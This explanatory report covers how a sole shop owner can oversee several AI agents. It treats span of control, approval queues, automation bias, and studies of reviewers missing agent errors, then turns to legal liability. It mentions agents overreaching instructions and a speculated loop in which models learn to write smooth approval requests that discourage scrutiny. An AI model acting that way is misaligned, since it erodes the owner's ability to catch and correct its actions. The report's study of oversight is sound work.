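Neglect time is difficult to measure in advance. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood timed simulated robots until they got stuck, but this consistently overestimated neglect time because people stepped in earlier, when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get round an obstacle. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring "activity time", which runs from one instruction until the robot stops making progress or receives another. They also expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to work out which one needs help and recall what it was doing.

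Unlike a simulated robot that stops moving when it hits a tree, an agent that has misread a supplier's pack size keeps placing orders. Its owner may therefore think it can work alone for a week, even though it went wrong on Monday morning.

### Waiting time

The basic formula assumes that the person attends to each machine as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time it spends waiting:

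fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

In the example above, the limit falls from six agents to five if the average wait is one minute, to three if it is six minutes, and to two if it is 16 minutes.

A machine waits either because its supervisor is busy with another machine or because the supervisor hasn't noticed a problem. To measure both, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Failing to notice a problem accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could handle in the harder session by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator.

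The 36% fall occurred with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In another version, the software recommended ways to avoid busy periods, and people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough. The revised formula still gives an upper limit.

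Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Keeping the owner below that level would reduce the number of agents they can supervise from six to four, even without any waits. Delays do less harm in a shop than on a battlefield, since an order for saucepans can usually wait until the afternoon. But the owner may miss an angry message from a café as easily as an operator misses a drifting drone.

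### The approval queue

Suppose the owner had to approve all 120 of the agents' daily actions, and each approval took four minutes, with three to check the action and one to put down other work and find the right order or message. The approvals would fill an eight-hour day.

With 108 approvals the owner would have 48 minutes to spare, which sounds manageable. But requests arrive unevenly. Three may come in while the owner is on the phone, and the quiet half-hour before the call doesn't help with them. If requests arrive at random and vary widely in length, queueing theory gives a simple formula:

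average wait = time per approval × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of the available time that approvals take up.

| Approvals a day | Share of an eight-hour day | Average wait before the owner starts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 1 minute |
| 60 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 84 | 70% | 9 minutes |
| 96 | 80% | 16 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 36 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 76 minutes |
| 120 | 100% | Keeps growing |

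Going from 60 approvals a day to 84 adds about five minutes to the average wait, while going from 108 to 114 adds 40. If every approval took exactly four minutes, the waits would be half as long but would rise in the same proportion. The table also assumes that requests arrive only during working hours. If the agents worked evenly round the clock, 80 of the 120 requests would arrive while the owner was away, and the owner would start the day with more than five hours of approvals waiting.

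If standing rules cover three quarters of the actions, 30 approvals remain, which take two hours at four minutes each. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the decisions that suit a standing rule tend to be the easy ones. If the 90 easy actions take three minutes each and the 30 hard ones take seven, the total is still 480 minutes, but removing the easy ones leaves three and a half hours of work. The owner's load then falls by 56% instead of 75%.

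The owner also cannot spend all day at the screen. Someone with two hours a day for approvals can handle at most 30 requests at four minutes each. Dealing with them in two sittings, morning and afternoon, would save some of the time lost in switching between jobs. Purchase orders can wait for the next sitting, but a customer who asks whether a dish is safe in the oven may buy one somewhere else before the owner replies.

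Agents can shorten the queue by looking for answers before they ask. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who can supply it. An agent can search old records, send a question or work on another part of its task. Searching can spare the person an interruption, but each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the delivery deadline for some mugs, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it's there. By the model's formula, the first search has a 30% chance of success, but after three failures, the fourth has only an 8% chance.

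An agent with other work to do is sometimes better off asking early, since it can do that work while the question waits. It can also keep searching for the answer and withdraw the question if it finds it first. Wang and colleagues prove that no method of scoring each agent separately can always pick the best question for the person to answer next, because the choice depends on the rest of the queue. In 864 simulated cases, their scheduling method, which evaluates agents in pairs, reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask. The simulated person always gave correct answers, so the gains with real people could be smaller.

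### A manager's span of control

Companies have a similar problem with human managers. A manager's span of control is the number of people who report to them. A wider span saves on managers' salaries but leaves each employee with less of the manager's time. Economists often model employees as solving the problems they can and passing the rest to their manager. In these models, the span depends on how often employees pass problems up and how long the manager spends on each one.

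If a clerk brings a manager five problems a day and each takes 12 minutes, the clerk uses an hour of the manager's time. A manager with six hours available can supervise six clerks. An agent that does ten times as much work as a clerk, and refers the same share of it to the manager, brings 50 problems a day. Those would take ten hours, so the manager can't keep up with even one such agent. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of how much one person is supervising, and the number of decisions that need attention is a more useful one.

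*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about legal accountability. It argues that the speed and volume of agents' work exceed the responsible person's span of control, which is already a strain with one agent and becomes acute with many. It also cites research that found oversight hardest to scale where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify. In the shop, this applies more to demand forecasts than to bookkeeping.

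The comparison with employees also fails because an owner can copy an agent. Recruiting and training a second human buyer takes weeks, but a second purchasing agent starts at once, with the same instructions and faults as the first. Ten human buyers are unlikely to all misread the same price list, but ten copies of one agent could easily do so. Reid and colleagues warn that agents in shared marketplaces can all reach the same decision at once because they are responding to the same signal. This could also happen inside one shop if two purchasing agents both saw the last saucepan sell and each ordered forty more.

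Identical faults can be easier to correct. Once the owner finds a mistake in one copy, a single change to the shared instructions may fix it in all of them, whereas the owner would have to tell ten employees individually.

Employees usually need less supervision over time, because they remember the answers to their questions. An agent may ask the same thing every week unless someone adds the answer to its instructions or stored notes. When a company has more employees than one manager can supervise, it hires another manager. A sole owner could add a manager agent, but Project Vend's experience with one, Seymour Cash, suggests that this may not reduce the number of bad decisions.

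### Oversight saturation

An overloaded owner can still keep the queue short by reading less of each request. If 120 requests arrive and the owner has two hours, each can have one minute. Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more activity than people can properly examine, and each additional agent adds to the load. Reviewers start to rely on the agents' output, tire of repeated requests and may eventually stop paying attention. Reid and colleagues warn that this can go on long before anything visibly fails. They base their account on known psychological effects and don't estimate how many requests it takes.

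They recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking signs of overload, such as the age of the oldest request, the time spent on each request and how often the reviewer overrules an agent. If the workload exceeds the maximum, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

A sole owner has no reviewers to add, so it makes sense to decide in advance which agent to pause. In the kitchenware shop, the advertising agent is a good candidate, since the shop can manage for a day or two without new adverts. An ordinary program could block that agent's requests whenever 15 approvals are waiting. The program should also record how long the owner spends on each approval. If the average falls from three minutes to 20 seconds, the owner has probably stopped reading the requests, though they may have become faster at reviewing them.

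### How many agents do people run at once?

The best direct evidence comes from software developers. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel. Eight said they usually ran three at once, and most ran two to four. Their maximum was generally between three and eight, although one described giving small, separate jobs to 20 cloud agents. The researchers invited only people with extensive experience of running more than two agents, so three may be high for developers in general.

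Many had started a second agent to fill the time while the first one worked, but they soon had no spare time left. One developer who ran five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Others, much like the drone operators, failed to notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer.

Long and colleagues then built a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention, and tested them with 16 developers. With these tools, developers completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A dashboard may therefore help someone keep track of more agents without making it easier to correct the agents' work.

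A person supervising agents cannot read everything they write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote at least 33.9 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while adults read about 5.3. At those rates, reading an hour's output from one agent would take more than six hours.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they settle for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The developers also oversaw agents by setting limits before the work started, planning it with the agent and watching the agent run. An owner who counts only the minutes spent on approvals will therefore underestimate the interaction time and overestimate the fan-out.

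*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields, which found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so most had short neglect times. It also reports a study of two systems that differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On the shop's 120 actions, that difference would add about three quarters of an hour a day to the owner's reviewing time. A supplier's accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how much supervision its agent will need.

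Some companies report much larger numbers of agents. *Outnumbered* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that ClickUp, a software company with 1,300 employees, has about 3,000 agents. The article calls this roughly three to one, though the figures give 2.3 to one. Each agent has a named owner, but the ratio doesn't show how many agents run at once or how closely anyone watches them. One employee used an agent to go from one webinar a month to six. The agent also treated confirming a moderator as an emergency and alerted her colleagues, so it took up their attention while saving hers.

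None of these figures comes from a small firm. The developers mostly worked for large technology companies and could often rely on automatic tests, but a shopkeeper can't use such tests to judge a reply to an angry customer. The kitchenware shop's owner would learn more from keeping a diary for a week of how long each agent works between instructions and how long each interaction takes. Dividing the first average by the second gives Olsen and Wood's version of fan-out. If the agents average 40 minutes of work for every ten minutes of interaction, four agents would fill the owner's day.

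## Does the supervising person catch the agents' mistakes?

Requiring the owner's approval is worth the owner's time only if the owner notices mistakes. The earlier calculations of which decisions to check were based on a reviewer catching 60% of errors. Recent experiments with AI agents suggest that people can catch far fewer, even when they try hard and feel confident in the result.

### Automation bias and complacency

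Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It can lead to errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong recommendation, such as to order 24 packs of glasses when the shop needs 24 glasses. It can also lead to errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine didn't point it out. A related problem is complacency, where people stop checking a machine closely after it has usually been right.

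In a cockpit-simulation experiment that the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 1998, every pilot who received a false alert to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine in response to such an alert, but would only reduce its power to idle. Another aviation study found no errors of commission, but a 55% rate of errors of omission.

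Complacency is most common when people have to do other work while they monitor the machine, as shop owners often do. It also affects experts, and practice doesn't remove it. Having a colleague present doesn't necessarily help, since one study found as much automation bias among pilots with a second crew member as among pilots flying alone.

### Checks that miss the mistake

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills, who each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed an automatic check, so the participant knew something was wrong. In the remaining two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

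Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Most of them did look for problems, and the researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

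The other two fixes came from a general check and from reading the code.

The biggest loss came when people ran checks that couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would show this. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The kitchenware shop's owner could make a similar mistake by checking twenty bookkeeping entries a month. If the sample contains no credit notes, all twenty can be right while the agent gets every credit note wrong.

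Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. How thoroughly they thought they had checked was more informative, at least when compared with their own usual rating. Of the 16 people who caught one hidden defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. An owner may therefore learn more by asking "Did I check this more carefully than usual?" than by asking "Am I sure?"

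People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, so the figures don't show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Frequent users of AI agents did no better than the others.

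A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task that had failed the automatic check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive because the second figure comes from only six people, though it fits older research on complacency. It would mean that an owner who catches a bad order might read only the next one carefully.

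The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 8% of the hidden defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Even so, it suggests that the shop's calculation may overstate the benefit of checking. At a catch rate of 39%, checking a €400 order prevents an average loss of about €8 instead of €12, which is still well above the €2 cost of a three-minute check. But the loss at which a check breaks even rises from €67 to about €100, so fewer small decisions are worth reviewing.

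A mistake that passes the obvious tests can also spread widely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and agents, reports a case from Lovable, a service that builds software from written descriptions. Lovable's agent wrote a login check that blocked authorised users and let unauthorised ones in. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Trying to open a user's record without logging in would probably have revealed the flaw, but a customer of such a service may not know to try.

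### What to show the reviewer

Most agents log their steps, so a natural way to help reviewers catch mistakes is to give them a better view of the log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tried this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent works in a web browser while the user watches or reads its log.

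In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 completed attempts, most often because it couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the log long and repetitive, and some trusted the agent despite concerns about its methods.

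The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A written summary linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family wouldn't bring guests.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
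| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The ranking of the displays is uncertain, because the gap between 39% and 65% is only six judgements out of 23 and each display came with different tasks. People's explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the ranking, and they often wrote that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price in one of them.

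In the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full log and highlighted the relevant evidence. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 using the ordinary log. But overall accuracy barely changed, rising from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement contributed to this, because a tick meant only that the agent claimed to have met the requirement. The researchers also wrote the highlights by hand, so an automatically generated display could be less reliable.

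Logs are hard to use partly because little in them matters. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 tasks that agents had carried out on the web. An average task took about 12 steps, and only three of them contained anything a person needed to verify the answer. The rest were page loads, scrolling and abandoned searches. A link to the source leaves out too much, because it may open the page without the filters the agent had set. If a purchasing agent searched only for pans sold without lids, the owner who follows its link may see a different list and not know why.

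One tool shows live copies of the important pages with the agent's filters and searches applied. In a study with 14 people, those who completed their checks correctly did so faster and with less effort when using the tool, but this doesn't establish that people caught more errors. The tool also found only 86% of the pages that contained evidence, so it could leave out the page with the mistake.

### How experienced developers check

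Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, and their findings help to explain why people settle for weak checks. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They gave it small tasks, waited a short time and reviewed the result. Some found that correcting an agent midway was unreliable, and one usually had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Each correction also meant more reviewing, because the agent might have changed something else too.

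Besides relying on test results, the developers used several shortcuts to check the agents' work. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the summary for anything odd. One gave the same request to two agents and felt safer if they agreed, although models tend to make the same errors.

These habits can be sensible when little is at stake. One developer let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another approved every line of software that other people would depend on. The same habits are riskier when the reviewer doesn't know the field. One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit", but admitted that he was no judge of Go.

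### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue, the inattention that comes with too many requests, existed before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that few people read or understand the permission screens when they install an app, and that people accept consent forms that look familiar. With agents, the request may also lack the information needed to judge it. A €45 refund looks harmless unless the owner knows that the same customer received one yesterday.

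In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry. So when an owner considers relaxing a limit because "I always approve these anyway", those approvals may reflect habit or haste more than trust.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request gave too little information, for example by showing a command without listing the files it would change.

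Even people who answer each request approve many actions they should refuse. In the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed actions one by one approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is only a formality, an agent is in practice more autonomous than the organisation's policy allows for. For example, if the kitchenware shop's owner approves every order without reading it, purchasing is officially at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but in practice closer to level 7, where the agent acts and then sends a note.

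Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of the agents more than the users. They argue that present systems are built around the agent, which interrupts when it needs permission to continue and describes the action in terms of its own process. To judge the action, the person has to know what the agent has done, what it plans to do next and what could go wrong. The request seldom explains this, so approving it is the quickest way to get the work finished. In the shop, an approval request might read "Place order 1184, €380?". A request designed around the owner would say that the order is for 288 glasses and that the shop sold 96 last year.

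Like Bainbridge, they warn that supervising erodes the skills it depends on. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train new models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the models may learn to write smooth requests that discourage scrutiny.

The reports about mishandled files give good support to the complaint about approval requests. The feedback loop is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment for their position paper, and they present the loop as a risk that could arise from how developers use feedback. They also answer two objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations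 help but can also create unwarranted trust. The third study of Magentic-UI supports this second reply, since its improved display made people more confident in wrong answers.

### Changes that help, and what they cost

Asking for approval at well-chosen points can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. They checked the work only at the end in one version and at points along the way in the other. A mathematical model set those points by comparing the time each check takes with the time needed to redo work after an error. Checking along the way cut the time to complete a task by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. Checking every step would also stop errors from spreading, but it can take as long as doing the job by hand.

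As a rough calculation for the shop, suppose an agent plans the spring range in six ten-minute stages, with a 10% chance of a mistake at each. The chance of a mistake in the first three stages is 27%. If a halfway check catches it, the agent doesn't have to repeat the last three stages, which saves about eight minutes on average. A two-minute check therefore looks worthwhile, provided the owner can spot the mistake. But the check takes up the owner's time, while much of the time it saves is the agent's. For a busy owner, the better reason to check halfway is that a list of twelve proposed products is easier to judge than a finished range with prices, orders and adverts.

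Developers already offer several ways for agents to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that ask for approval of a whole plan and others that interrupt only when the agent tries to leave a protected workspace. Some let the reviewer edit a proposal as well as accept or reject it. Editing suits purchase orders, because the owner often wants the same pan but fewer of them. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reviewing related actions in a batch. If the owner sees the week's five orders together, two orders for the same saucepan are much easier to notice.

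Standing rules reduce requests further, but they can also reduce protection. In the permission experiment, people who wrote their own rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who approved each step. The gap was 25 percentage points among the first 94 people analysed (95% confidence interval 10 to 40), but its size is uncertain because only 16 of them wrote rules. This is a concern for the kitchenware shop, which uses standing rules for most refunds, adverts and bookkeeping entries. Before adopting a new rule, the owner could test it on last month's actions and look for any it would have wrongly allowed.

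Less is known about requiring reviewers to produce evidence of their own. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own answer before they see the agent's, which also leaves a record of how often the two differ. For an order of glasses, the owner could take a few seconds to write down "about 100" before opening the proposal, and would then notice at once that the agent's 288 was far higher. This would also have helped with the aquarium question, because anyone who first wrote down the prices they needed would have looked for the child's price. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so an owner who has to do this thirty times a day will probably stop within days. It makes more sense for the few decisions that could do serious damage.

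The largest improvement in catching errors followed feedback. Halfway through the coding experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of them recognised the defect. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain, and one participant said the results made him suspect a trap. In ordinary work, people are seldom told about the mistakes they missed.

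### When the reviewer wants the result

The owner of a one-person company sets the goal, wants the result and checks the work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating these roles so that the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving, but a sole owner can't do that. An owner who wants an advert to run before the weekend has a reason to approve it on Friday afternoon, and no colleague will check whether they read it.

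But the owner has a stronger incentive to check carefully than many employees do. An employee whose manager counts completed tasks gains from approving quickly, while the owner pays for bad orders. Older research on automation bias found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. This accountability should help most with losses the owner will soon notice, such as unsold saucepans, and is likely to help less with a tax mistake that comes to light two years later.

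The owner who sets the goal can also change it. In the first Magentic-UI study, several people revised what they wanted after seeing the result. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five were enough. That was reasonable, but a tired owner can excuse poor work the same way. A short note written before the agent starts, such as "under €3,000 and delivered by 1 March", makes it harder to lower the standard without noticing.

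A sole owner also has to review work in fields they have never studied. A kitchenware seller who knows pans well may still be a poor judge of tax returns, advertising data and computer code. In the coding experiment, the less experienced programmers were much worse at finding hidden defects but no less confident. The owner should therefore be wary of feeling sure about a tidy-looking tax return, and have an outside accountant check it.

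The studies provide limited evidence about such an owner. The Magentic-UI participants all worked for a large technology firm, as did 12 of the 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed. These people knew agents well, and the developers barely had to think about the cost of running them. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble. But in the coding experiment, knowledge of programming helped people find defects, and experience with agents made no difference. By the same reasoning, a shopkeeper who has never worked in technology could be good at spotting a bad stock order.

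The experiments also differ from work in a shop. Half of the answers in the last Magentic-UI study were wrong, and a third of the coding tasks contained a hidden defect. If only one in twenty of the shop's orders is bad, the owner has less reason to stay alert and may catch a smaller share. But an order for saucepans is much shorter than a computer program, so its mistakes may be easier to see. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how everyday users check AI output.

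The owner can measure how often they catch mistakes by planting some. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends mixing false proposals with real ones and blocking the false ones before they take effect. In the shop, an ordinary program could alter one approval request each working day, for example by changing 24 glasses to 24 packs. It would keep the original request, block the altered one even if the owner approved it, and tell the owner afterwards.

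At three minutes a check, this test would take about an hour a month. If the owner caught 12 of 20 planted mistakes, the true catch rate could be from about 40% to 80%, and the test would cover only the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. Copying real errors from the shop's past would make it more realistic. The owner would also find out when they had approved a mistake, such as an order for 288 glasses. Ordinary approvals don't provide that feedback.

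## Who is legally liable for what an agent does?

An AI agent can't be held liable when its mistakes get past the business owner, because courts and legislatures treat it as a thing rather than a legal person. It can't own money, make a contract in its own name or be sued. Anyone seeking compensation therefore has to claim against a person or company involved, such as the business that uses the agent, the owner of that business, or the company that sells the software.

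Who is liable depends on the type of claim. A wholesaler who wants payment for an order relies on contract law, while a customer with a burnt hand relies on the law of negligence or of defective products. Courts have decided very few cases about AI agents, so lawyers mostly predict outcomes from older rules, which differ between countries.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within a week, and spent months asking for a partial refund. An Air Canada representative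 admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The wording about a separate legal entity was his paraphrase, and the airline may not have put the point so strongly.

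Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website, so the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's replies as for any other page. He analysed the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. He found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline also couldn't explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

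The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The ruling contains two C$10 addition errors, and its figures for the flights give damages of C$670.88 when these are corrected.

The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and in another case the Civil Resolution Tribunal described its earlier decisions as persuasive but "not binding". Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada did not give the tribunal information about how the chatbot worked or the contract terms it wanted to rely on. A business that could show careful testing and clear terms might do better. Sookman (2024) regards the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot only gave information, so the tribunal did not have to consider software that places orders or makes payments.

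The cooking school that bought twelve pans on the customer agent's advice could make a similar claim against the kitchenware shop. If the school claimed negligence, it would have to show that the shop was careless, so the shop owner's records of testing the agent would be useful evidence. Arguing that nobody could have predicted the agent's answer would probably help the owner less. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the precise way it happened was. The paper argues that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made such harm foreseeable to anyone who deploys one.

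### When a mistaken order still binds

Suppose the purchasing agent misreads the pack size again and prepares a €380 order to a wholesaler for 288 glasses instead of 24, and the owner approves the order unread.

American law is unusually direct about contracts made by software. Most states have adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Its official comments explain that the program's actions bind whoever uses it, whether or not anyone reviewed the transaction, because the program is a tool and people are generally responsible for the results of using their tools. One example is a carmaker's computer that sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and arranges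 delivery.

The drafters foresaw programs that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Under Minnesota's version, *Automated Transactions* in the Minnesota Statutes, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. So an owner could owe money for an order they never saw.

Under a federal provision in the U.S. Code, a contract can't be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. An owner might dispute that attribution if a thief had taken over the agent's account. The owner's argument would be weaker if the agent had misread a pack size, since it was doing the job the owner had given it. The shop's €400 limit might not help the owner either if the agent exceeded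 it, because a wholesaler can't be expected to know about an instruction it has never seen.

The owner might instead rely on the law of mistake, which the model law mostly leaves unchanged. The model law does add a protection for individuals who make an error when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Under Minnesota Statutes, they can avoid the effect of the error if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it, they report it promptly, and they meet further conditions. This could help a customer who types 10 instead of 1 in the shop's chat window. The shop can reduce the risk of such disputes by asking customers to confirm a summary before each purchase. The protection doesn't cover the order for glasses, because the agent made that error and is not an individual.

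Under general American contract law, a court may release a party from a contract based on a serious mistake if the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake. But a party that accepted the risk of the mistake is usually still bound. A wholesaler that serves restaurants would probably see nothing odd in an order for 288 glasses. If the agent had ordered 28,800, the owner would have a much better case for release.

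Courts have more difficulty deciding what the other side knew if that side also used software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that a program had made at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on an exchange. No person had known about the trades as they happened. The court looked at what the programmer knew and intended, and refused to set the trades aside for mistake. The program was deterministic, so it always responded to the same input in the same way. A language model doesn't, so a future court may find its developer's state of mind much less informative and look at the user's instructions instead.

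A shop owner in the European Union doesn't get the 14 days that consumers usually have to cancel an online purchase, because the shop is buying as a business. The cheapest solution is probably to call the wholesaler before the glasses leave the warehouse.

### What a limited company protects

If the owner hasn't set up a company, the owner and the shop are the same person in law, and creditors can pursue the owner's savings. A limited company is a separate legal person with its own contracts and debts, so its owner can normally lose only what they put into it. If the company owed €20,000 in damages and had €15,000, the claimant would usually not recover the remaining €5,000.

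**Personal guarantees** remove this protection for particular debts. Banks and landlords often ask the owner of a small company to promise to pay if the company doesn't, and some wholesalers do too. An owner who guarantees a wholesaler's account may have to pay for an agent's mistaken orders. The shop's cap is €2,000 a week, so with 30 days to pay, the agent could order more than €8,000 worth of goods before the first bill was due.

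**The owner's own negligence** can also make them personally liable, for example if they carelessly injure a customer while working for the company. If an agent gave a customer dangerous advice, the claimant would have to show that the owner was careless in setting up the agent, supervising it or approving its reply. In a one-person company, the claimant wouldn't also have to establish which employee was at fault, which can be hard in a large company.

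A company's director may not be personally liable for purely financial losses. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), a company run largely by one man had given two people over-optimistic forecasts for a health-food shop. The company no longer existed by the time the case was decided, so the claimants pursued its director. Britain's House of Lords refused to hold him liable because he had not personally assumed responsibility for the advice. By this reasoning, the owner of an English company would probably not have to compensate the cooking school personally, though telling customers "I personally check every answer" would weaken that defence.

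**Courts can also hold a company's owners personally liable for its debts**, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They do so rarely, and the tests differ from place to place. American courts consider whether the owner mixed personal and company money, left the company with far too little money for the risks it took, or used it to commit fraud. English courts apply stricter tests. A sole owner can mix personal and company money more easily than an owner who shares the company with others. An agent that can pay from both bank accounts could also mix the money, for example by paying the owner's gas bill from the company's account.

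### Software suppliers and insurers

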